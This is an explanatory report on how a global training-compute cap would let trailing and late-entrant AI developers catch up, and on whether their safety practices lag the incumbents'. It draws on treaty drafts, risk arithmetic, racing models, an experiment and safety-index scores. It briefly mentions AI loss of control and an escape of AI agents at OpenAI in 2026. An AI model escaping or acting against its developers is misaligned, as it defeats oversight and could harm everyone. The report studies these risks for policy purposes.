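# Safety practice and regulatory capacity among late-entrant AI developers under a global compute cap

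## What is a training-compute cap, and why would it let newcomers catch up?

A training-compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. No country has adopted one, but since 2023 researchers and campaign groups have drafted several treaties based on such a cap, mostly because they fear that developers will otherwise build systems nobody can control.

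A cap would also change who is at the front of the field. The leading companies got there in large part by using more computation than their rivals. They would have to stop at the cap, while the firms and governments behind them could keep using more until they reached it too. After some years, many developers might have joined the few leaders at the limit. Some of these newcomers would have little experience with dangerous models, and some of their governments would have none. Anyone who wants a cap for safety therefore has to ask whether the newcomers would be as careful as the companies they had caught up with.

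An *incumbent* is a developer at or near the frontier (the most capable models of the day) when the cap takes effect. A *late entrant* is a firm or state that reaches the cap after that. Nobody can observe late entrants yet, so the closest evidence comes from *trailing developers*, those now behind the frontier.

### What the cap counts

To train a model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Specialised chips do this through additions and multiplications known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations. The similar term FLOP/s refers to a chip's speed. Training totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times as much work as 10^24. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown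 (2023) name OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first training run to pass 10^25 FLOP.

A training-compute cap uses the number of operations in training as a proxy for what a model can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives the usual reasons. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and more capable models tend to carry more risk. Compute also requires physical chips from a small number of suppliers, which inspectors can find and count. The measure is crude, and researchers disagree, for example, about whether the total should include post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after its main run.

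### Where the proposals put the ceiling

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the simplest version, a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that wants to postpone AI much smarter than humans, for decades if necessary. The draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also lists a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Without that limit, a developer could take an existing model and put it through a second large training run.

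Other proposals set very different thresholds. The table combines those collected by Scholefield and colleagues with those from a later comparison in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Two of the proposals would reserve a range of training compute for an international laboratory.

| Proposal | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Ceiling for ordinary developers (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22 | 10^24 |
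| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 10^21 | 10^24; international laboratory only above it |
| Tolga Bilge | 10^23 | 10^23; international laboratory only above it, total ban from 2.5×10^25 |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | none listed |
| Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues | none listed | 10^25 |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10^25 | none listed |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 |
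| Anthony Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

Governments have used similar thresholds to regulate developers without capping how much compute they can use. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26.

The level of the cap largely determines how many late entrants there can be. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from a trailing Chinese company, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. Both exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24. Under that ceiling, many developers could reach the limit on the first day, so there would be little catching up to do. Under a cap of 10^27, the field would be much smaller for some years, and its models would be much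 stronger.

Under a low cap, a late entrant could train with all the compute allowed and still have no model to match the incumbents' older ones. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, including those that incumbents trained with more compute than the new limit allows.

### Why followers catch up

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how AI capabilities spread. A developer invests a sum of money *i*. Hardware prices determine how many operations that money buys, *f_h(i)*, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model performs after that many operations. Performance is therefore

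*p = f_a(f_h(i))*.

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys a better model each year, so while small developers reproduce last year's best model, rich ones can build a better one. In this framework, capabilities spread, but the biggest spenders stay ahead and reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones.

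That changes when the leaders hit a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues mean technical and practical ceilings. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them very little since. Once the leaders can't improve any further, smaller developers catch up.

Under a legal compute cap *B*, their formula gives an incumbent at the cap performance *f_a(B)*, however much money it has. Only better algorithms can improve its best model, because cheaper chips and a larger budget no longer help. A follower still gets *f_a(f_h(i))*, which rises with its budget and with every fall in chip prices until the compute it can buy, *f_h(i)*, equals *B*. The cap therefore removes the part of the performance effect that comes from hardware and leaves the access effect intact.

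Under a cap, the leaders' training runs would stop growing while chips kept getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years, which would halve the price of a run at the cap over the same period. The incumbents' algorithms would also spread as employees changed jobs and rivals rebuilt methods from hints. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories followed OpenAI's first "reasoning" model within months. Secrecy slows this spread (OpenAI published far less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2) but has not stopped it. Each year, more developers would be able to afford a run at the cap and would know how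 to use it effectively.

### A worked example

Suppose the cap is 5×10^26 FLOP and the incumbents are already there. A follower's largest run so far is 5×10^25, a tenth of that. Assume that its runs grow fivefold a year. The time it needs is the *t* that solves 5^*t* = 10, so

*t* = ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years.

If there were no cap and the leader also grew fivefold a year, then after the same 1.4 years the follower would be at 5×10^26 and the leader at 5×10^27. The gap would still be tenfold, and would remain so for as long as both kept growing at that rate.

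The assumed growth rate is generous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, but the biggest spenders achieved that rate. A follower with less money, or one that export controls cut off from the best chips, may grow more slowly.

| Follower's growth in training compute | Time to close a tenfold gap | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
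|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Threefold a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Twofold a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Flat budget, chip prices halve every two years | 6.6 years | 13 years |

Forecasts of how long followers would take to catch up if the leaders stopped entirely give similar timescales. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that a joint US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next actor caught up. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China would take about a year, even though it puts the present American lead at only four to eight months. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers learn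 from American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, so their progress would also slow if the Americans stopped. These forecasts are judgements about capability, while the example is a calculation about compute, so they do not confirm one another, but they do suggest that a tenfold lead in compute would be gone within a few years.

All of this assumes that the cap holds. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists the loss of the leaders' head start and the larger number of competing laboratories among the downsides of capping compute. It also discusses what might happen if the cap ended suddenly. Incumbents might jump to where they would have been without the cap, or they might only resume their old pace. The author expects something in between. A full jump would quickly undo much of the convergence.

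### The same compute, a different model

Two developers can each use 5×10^26 FLOP and get models of quite different quality, because quality also depends on data, staff, the skill to run thousands of chips together efficiently, and the work done before the final training run. Epoch AI finds that most of the compute at AI laboratories goes to experiments, and that even the trailing Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A cap on the size of any one run does not limit how many experiments a developer can do, so an incumbent with ten times as many chips could try ten times as many ideas before its final run.

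Late entrants can also catch up faster through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times further, though probably not ten times, and concludes that trailing developers today cannot make up a tenfold shortage of compute through better methods alone. A cap would close the compute gap by itself, so distillation would only have to help with whatever incumbents still did better. Incumbents could make that harder by withholding their best models.

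What a training run at the cap can produce after five or ten years depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use threefold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. That figure relies mainly on the falling cost of running models, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them. Estimates can vary widely even within a single method, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), where one set of direct estimates ranges from 0.1 to 1.6 units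 a year on the paper's capability scale.

Part of the trouble may be that algorithmic progress has no single rate. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) show that gains depend on the size of the training run, and that the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured improvement at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale). If progress comes in rare jumps that help mainly at large scale, the average rate over the past decade is a poor predictor of the next five years.

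Compounded over five years, Tadepalli's low figure would let a training run at the cap match one that used about 8 times as much compute at the start of the period. The central figure would make that about 100 times, and the high figure about 24,000 times. Depending on which figure is right, a fixed cap could keep capability nearly constant or barely limit it.

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea. Restricting research would also affect the number of late entrants. If research continues and efficiency triples each year, the follower in the example could match the incumbents' first capped models in about 2.1 years without using more compute. If its compute also grew fivefold a year, it would need about ten months. Developers with much less compute would catch up later, still using only a fraction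 of the cap. If research stopped, only developers who could pay for a training run at the cap would catch up, and their number would depend mainly on money and chip prices. A research ban might be hard to sustain, because, as Barnett points out, restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Who the late entrants would be

"Late entrant" covers developers in very different positions. One example is a new firm in an incumbent's country, perhaps founded by former employees of an incumbent. It can hire experienced staff and rent the same chips, and its government already deals with frontier companies. But the firm has no established organisational habits or track record.

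Trailing firms in established AI countries, such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, already have models, researchers and customers of their own. But these two are short of compute. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic, one of the American leaders, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. A cap would make this shortage less important, so firms like these would probably be among the first to reach the cap. Their governments know the AI industry but have not had to supervise models at that level.

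A state-backed project in a country new to frontier AI would have the most catching up to do. It would have to buy chips, attract researchers from abroad and most likely start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its government would be setting up a developer and a regulator at about the same time, and might own the developer while running the regulator. Some of the work could also be hidden from inspectors, since Barnett expects that states may not want them near chips in sensitive military data centres. An international authority could provide some of the missing oversight, for instance by monitoring declared training runs and ordering pauses, as *Article IV* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty draft would allow. Such projects would probably be rare for a long time under a cap near 10^27 FLOP, but under a cap near 10^24, a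 government with a modest budget and some good engineers could be among the first to try.

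## Why might a late entrant raise the risk for everyone?

If a developer is careless with a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people who never used it and had no say in how the developer built it. A cap would let more developers build models as powerful as the incumbents', which could raise the risk in two ways. First, more developers at the cap means more chances for a terrible mistake, and careless developers add more to this risk than careful ones. Second, a developer trying to catch up may have stronger reasons to cut corners, and its rivals may then do the same. The first risk grows with the number of developers even if nobody is racing, while a race needs only two developers, so the two arguments need separate tests.

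### When does the least careful developer decide the outcome?

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to provide it. Protection from an AI disaster is a public good in this sense. How much one careless participant matters depends on how everyone's efforts combine. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett describes three possibilities:

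- With a *weakest-link* good, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets. If a disease survives in one country, the world has not eradicated it.
- With a *summation* good, the contributions add up. A cut in greenhouse gases helps equally wherever it happens.
- With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution matters. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them.

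If *s_1* to *s_n* are the participants' efforts, the amount available to everyone is min(*s_1*, …, *s_n*) for a weakest-link good, *s_1* + … + *s_n* for a summation good and max(*s_1*, …, *s_n*) for a best-shot good.

Deliberate misuse of AI comes closest to the weakest-link case. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it. If seven out of eight developers have excellent safeguards, a determined attacker will use the eighth developer's model. Improving safeguards at the other seven won't stop that attacker, though it may stop people who don't try other models. A careless developer far behind the frontier may be harmless because its model isn't good enough to help, but a cap would eventually let it catch up.

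Accidents are closer to the summation case, because any developer can have one and one developer's precautions do little to prevent another's accident. Many accidents would mainly hurt the developer and its customers, so a newcomer's carelessness would matter less to the rest of the world.

Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it, is partly a weakest-link problem, because one failure could be enough to harm everyone, however careful the other developers were. But every developer with a sufficiently powerful model is a separate source of risk, so even careful developers add to the total. Safety research is often a best-shot good, because one laboratory can discover a method that all the others then use.

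One advantage of weakest-link goods is that participants have less reason to leave the work to others. If every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one knows that its effort will decide the outcome. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theoretical prediction that free-riding would be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. Their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed it.

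Even a willing participant can be the weak link if it lacks the means to do better. Barrett (2007) argues in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that free-riding should not have threatened the campaign against smallpox, but that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease and needed help. A late entrant that wants to be careful but doesn't know how would be in a similar position, and incumbents could help by sharing what they know.

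A developer that saves money by skipping tests poses a different problem. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett explains that if the last country would rather not eliminate a disease even after all the others have, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by shirking whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. AI safety could easily take this form, because a developer bears the expense and delay of its own safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the damage from a catastrophe.

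### Adding up the risks

Suppose that developer *i* has a probability *p_i* of causing a global disaster in a given year, and that the developers' risks are independent. The probability that at least one of them causes a disaster is

*P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)*.

The product is the chance that every developer gets through the year safely. Nobody knows the real values of *p_i*, so the numbers below are invented. They start with three incumbents, then add five late entrants. The last column assumes the same risks each year for ten years, with each year independent of the others.

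| Developers at the cap | Chance of disaster in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Three incumbents at 1% each | 3.0% | 26% |
| The same, plus five entrants at 1% each | 7.7% | 55% |
| The same, plus five entrants at 4% each | 20.9% | 90% |
| As in the row above, but incumbents halve their risk | 19.7% | 89% |
| Incumbents at 1%, entrants cut theirs from 4% to 2% | 12.3% | 73% |

Even if the five entrants are as careful as the incumbents, they raise the annual risk by almost five percentage points, only because there are more developers. If each is four times as risky as an incumbent, their carelessness adds another 13 points.

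Entrants that matched the incumbents' standards would therefore still raise the total risk. Even if they were five times as careful as the incumbents, with a risk of 0.2% each, the total would rise from 3.0% to 3.9%. Any newcomer with some risk of its own raises the total, unless its arrival makes the others safer.

Once the careless entrants have joined, improving their safety practice lowers the total risk much more than improving the incumbents' does. If just one entrant cuts its risk from 4% to 2%, the total falls to 19.2%, a bigger reduction than all three incumbents achieve by halving theirs. An incumbent that cares about the total might do more good by helping a newcomer than by perfecting its own tests.

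The incumbents' care still lowers the overall risk, so this isn't a pure weakest-link problem. When the individual risks are small, *P* is close to their sum, which here is 23%, against an exact figure of 20.9%. The risk therefore behaves roughly like a summation good, with the careless developers contributing most of the sum.

### What if the developers fail together?

The risks from different developers may not be independent. Several late entrants might build on the same open-weight model and inherit the same hidden fault, or every developer might rely on the same safety test and miss the same problem. Their disasters would then tend to happen in the same years.

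Whatever the correlation, *P* cannot be lower than the largest individual risk or higher than the sum of all the risks. In the example with careless entrants, it must lie between 4% and 23%. The lower limit applies when the failures overlap as much as they can, so that whenever a safer developer fails, all the riskier ones fail too. In that case the number of developers doesn't matter, and eight at 1% each are no more likely to produce a disaster than one at 1%. But careless entrants at 4% still raise the total to 4%. This is a true weakest-link problem, because the incumbents could halve their own risk without changing that figure.

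Correlation makes a year with at least one disaster less likely, but the average stays at 0.23 disasters a year because those that do happen are more likely to happen together. This clustering is an improvement if the world could not recover from even one disaster, since only the first would matter, but it could be worse if the world could recover from one and not from five at once.

One company's risk can also affect another's over time. An accident at one might frighten the others into taking more care. But a newcomer that succeeds commercially with few safeguards might persuade incumbents to relax theirs. If the three incumbents in the example each responded to careless entrants by letting their risk double to 2%, the total risk would rise from 20.9% to 23.3%.

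### Good intentions and bad judgement

A careful, well-meaning developer can also be dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action alone, and each must estimate whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value and goes ahead.

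For example, until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

In their model, the action has a true value *V\**, and each agent sees that value plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be good with probability *p = 1 − F(−V\*)*. The probability that at least one of *N* agents makes this mistake is *1 − (1 − p)^N*, which is the earlier formula when every agent has the same risk.

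Suppose agents' errors in estimating an action's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of getting the sign wrong. The chance that at least one agent acts is 40% with three agents, about 50% with four, and 75% with eight. If the action were releasing a dangerous model's parameters, which nobody could reliably take back, going from three developers to eight would nearly double the chance of a release, even if the five additional developers had good intentions and average judgement.

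As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent demand more evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, with true values spread around zero, an agent should act only if the apparent value is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. Incumbents that had settled on a sensible threshold among themselves would have to raise it as newcomers arrived, and the newcomers would have to adopt it too.

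The effect may be weaker among AI developers, because they read much of the same research and may run the same tests, so their errors are not independent. Having more developers also makes it more likely that someone will take a beneficial step that the others wrongly reject. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action in general and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not bear out their principle. This is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is less convincing for a release that is irreversible and potentially catastrophic, because one wrong decision may do far more harm than waiting.

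### Why a developer that is behind might cut corners

So far, each developer's risk has been a fixed number. In models of technology races, each developer instead chooses how much risk to take based on what its rivals are doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can improve its chance of finishing first by taking fewer precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

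More teams can make disaster more likely, and so can more *enmity*, meaning how much each team minds a rival's victory. Both effects are stronger when taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the precipice* also reports that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. A team that knows a rival is just ahead can see when a small cut in safety would win the race, although a team that learned the gap was enormous might stop hurrying. The inspections needed to enforce a cap could therefore add to the danger by revealing how close the competitors are.

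A much simpler calculation shows how being behind can change a team's choice. Give a safe victory by the team itself a value of 1, a safe victory by a rival a value of 1 − *e*, and a disaster a value of 0, where *e* is the enmity and runs from 0 to 1. A careful team wins with probability *w* and causes no disaster. If it cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to *w′*, but after a win its AI causes a disaster with probability *r*. Assuming that the rivals are safe, cutting corners pays when

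*e > w′r / (w′ − w)*.

Suppose *r* is 20%. If cutting corners would raise a team's chance of winning an even race from 50% to 80%, it is worthwhile once *e* is above 0.53. For a trailing team that could go from 10% to 40%, the threshold is 0.27. Both would gain 30 percentage points, but the trailing team would win less often, so its unsafe AI would cause fewer disasters. A leader with a 90% chance of winning could gain at most 10 points, which isn't worth a 20% risk at any level of enmity.

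These numbers depend on the trailing team being close enough for recklessness to help, since a team too far behind would lose even if it skipped every safety test. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A compute cap would help it close the gap, and so could lead it to take the risk. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology in return for the leader's other discoveries.

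### What happened when people played the race

There is very little direct evidence that falling behind makes people less careful. The most relevant experiment is by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Participants played in pairs, with each player running an imaginary company. In every round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on there was a 20% chance after each round that it would end. The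 player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices exposed a winner to a *setback*, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

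Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict their behaviour. The data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

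The researchers added the 10% group later, after players did not behave as their model predicted. People in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference. But the lower risk may not be the whole explanation, because the groups took part at different times and differed in makeup. About 69% of the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

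The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis after the main predictions had failed, and it depends on which regression one uses. In the two simpler regressions that include race position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often (coefficients of 0.106 and 0.065, neither significant at the 5% level). In the two more complex ones, which allow the effect of position to vary with the previous round's choices, the main coefficient is negative, as the title would suggest, at −0.238 (p = 0.113) and −0.296 (p = 0.048). The second of these means that being one step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%.

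Even that applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. After rounds where both chose Unsafe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe more often (the relevant coefficients from the same regression sum to about +0.2).

Being behind in this game also differs from being a late entrant. Both players started level and only their choices moved them, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the opponent. A player one step behind had chosen Unsafe exactly two fewer times. A late entrant would be behind because it started later or had less money, whatever its attitude to safety, and the experiment included no such player.

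The evidence that people copy their opponents is better. In all four regressions that include the opponent's last move, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In the most complex regression, among players who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe rather than Safe. This result was also exploratory, and it weakens in the preregistered model (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against concluding from any of these associations that one round caused behavior in the next. Still, copying may be a bigger worry than desperation when it comes to late entrants, because one careless newcomer could make established developers less careful too.

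In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so it leaves out the harm an AI disaster could do to others. If an unsafe choice could have cost both players their earnings, some people might have been more careful for the other person's sake. Others might have taken more risks because their own caution would not protect them from a reckless opponent. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

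### Does a cap stop the race?

A race is most dangerous when the winner gets something the losers can never have. Once the incumbents reach the cap, they cannot pull ahead by training with more compute. An entrant that reaches it three years later gains no decisive advantage, because others already have models trained with the same amount. This is like lowering *e* in the calculation above, because a developer loses less if a rival wins and is less likely to benefit from cutting corners.

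Incumbents may benefit most from a binding compute cap, because it would relieve some of the competitive pressure on them. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any single laboratory from slowing down alone. This pressure clearly affects leading companies as well as those behind them.

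Developers below the cap would still race to reach it. Each month of delay would still lose them customers and investors, and a government might want a national model before its neighbour had one. Safety tests would delay them just as much as before. The pressure should ease once they reach the cap, provided they expect it to last. If they expect it to collapse, both they and the incumbents have a reason to prepare for the next race.

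A cap on training compute could also shift the race to algorithms rather than end it. If research continues without restriction, a new method might give one developer a large lead even when everyone uses the same amount of compute.

### What if models at the cap are not very dangerous?

The earlier example held each developer's risk constant as more developers entered. But a cap is meant to keep models less dangerous than they would otherwise become. If no model under the cap could do serious global harm, even a developer with no safety team would add almost nothing to the risk of a global disaster.

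The cap doesn't have to be that strict to offset the risk the newcomers add. Suppose it makes every developer one-eighth as dangerous. Each incumbent's annual risk of causing a disaster falls from 1% to 0.125%, and each careless entrant's falls from 4% to 0.5%. All eight together then have a 2.8% chance of causing a disaster in a year, slightly less than the three incumbents had without the cap. The entrants are still more dangerous, so halving their risk would still help more than halving the incumbents', but either would reduce the total risk by much less than it would without the cap.

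The same reasoning applies to the choice between a low cap and a high one. A low cap lets in more developers but should make each less dangerous. If forty weak developers each carry a risk of 0.05%, the risks add up to 2.0%, which may be lower than the total for a few strong developers. Under a very low cap, how carefully incumbents handle their older, stronger models might matter more than anything a newcomer does.

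Better algorithms would keep making models trained at the compute cap more capable. A cap that kept models too weak to be dangerous in its first year might no longer do so in its fifth, when many late entrants would be arriving. The risk from each developer would then be rising at the same time as the number of developers.

### Could society cope with a careless developer?

Someone who accepts all of this could still argue that the world can prepare for the likely failures instead of relying on every developer to be careful. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which capabilities developers create and release becomes less practical as the number of developers grows. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more compute than GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020. They also argue that some developers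 will always release models without safeguards, and that even if some countries require safeguards, more permissive countries will probably remain.

One framework divides the path to damage into stages. After a capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the attempt causes initial harm, and wider consequences follow. Society can intervene at each stage by *avoiding* the harmful use, *defending* against the initial harm or *remedying* its consequences. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognise such emails, and plant false documents so that a thief cannot trust what is stolen.

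If each of the three kinds of measure halved the expected damage that got past the previous one, together they would reduce it to an eighth. They would also work whichever developer had made the model. Good email security, for example, protects against models from careless newcomers, secret projects and developers that never joined the agreement, whereas a company's strict safety policy covers only its own models.

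Governments may have more reason to pay for limiting damage than for prevention abroad. Barrett notes that each country gets only a fraction of the global benefit from preventing a bioterrorist attack and cannot rely on the others to stop one. He therefore expects countries to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Under the same incentives, countries would become better at withstanding the harm careless AI developers cause but do less to make those developers safer.

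A cap would give these defences more time. While followers were catching up, governments and companies could study the incumbents' models and prepare for carelessly developed versions of them. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a similar reason for pacing development, which is that society needs time to harden itself against new capabilities. But the cap would also reduce the defenders' advantage, because a late entrant's carelessly developed model might be nearly as good as the best one available for defence. Without a cap, the leading companies would have stronger models than any follower and could use them to find and repair weaknesses first.

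Adaptation can help more with some kinds of disaster than others. Email fraud happens constantly, so defenders can learn from their failures. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to attacks on critical infrastructure and to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, but only as illustrations, and they don't claim that particular measures would work. A sudden disaster with no earlier, smaller version would give defenders nothing to practise on, and a severe enough one might leave nobody to carry out the remedies.

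## Do newer and trailing developers have weaker safety practices today?

On the available evidence, most newer and trailing developers have weaker safety practices. Trailing developers publish fewer safety tests than the incumbents, most have no written policy on severe risks, and their models are often easier to misuse. But part of the gap is in what companies disclose, and some rich American companies do about as badly as the Chinese ones. The best-known escape of AI agents in 2026 also happened at an incumbent, OpenAI.

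The cause of the gap matters as much as its size. If developers are careless because they are new, a cap that lets in newcomers will add careless developers. If the cause is something else, such as the priorities of a company's leaders, some newcomers could be as careful as the best incumbents.

### How nine companies score

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth, and apparently still the latest as of early December 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the subjects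 they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in six domains.

Two of the six domains matter most here. *Risk assessment* covers the tests a company has run on its current flagship model. *Safety frameworks* covers the written policies that link levels of risk to required safeguards.

| Company | Home | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Has published a framework |
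|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D- | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
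| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The top three developers average 2.3, and the other six average 0.75. In risk assessment, the reviewers found almost nothing to grade at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. The top three documented their tests, gave outside testers access before release and offered rewards to people who reported flaws.

Even the leaders did poorly by the reviewers' standards. None of the nine had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. On *existential safety*, which includes plans for controlling much more powerful systems, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F.

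The gap has also widened. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.67 and Google DeepMind 2.08, both close to their previous scores. The average score of the five trailing companies in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84, even though Meta improved. Some of that fall may be because the institute added a reviewer, an indicator on safety incidents and another on military use.

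### Who has a framework and a safety team?

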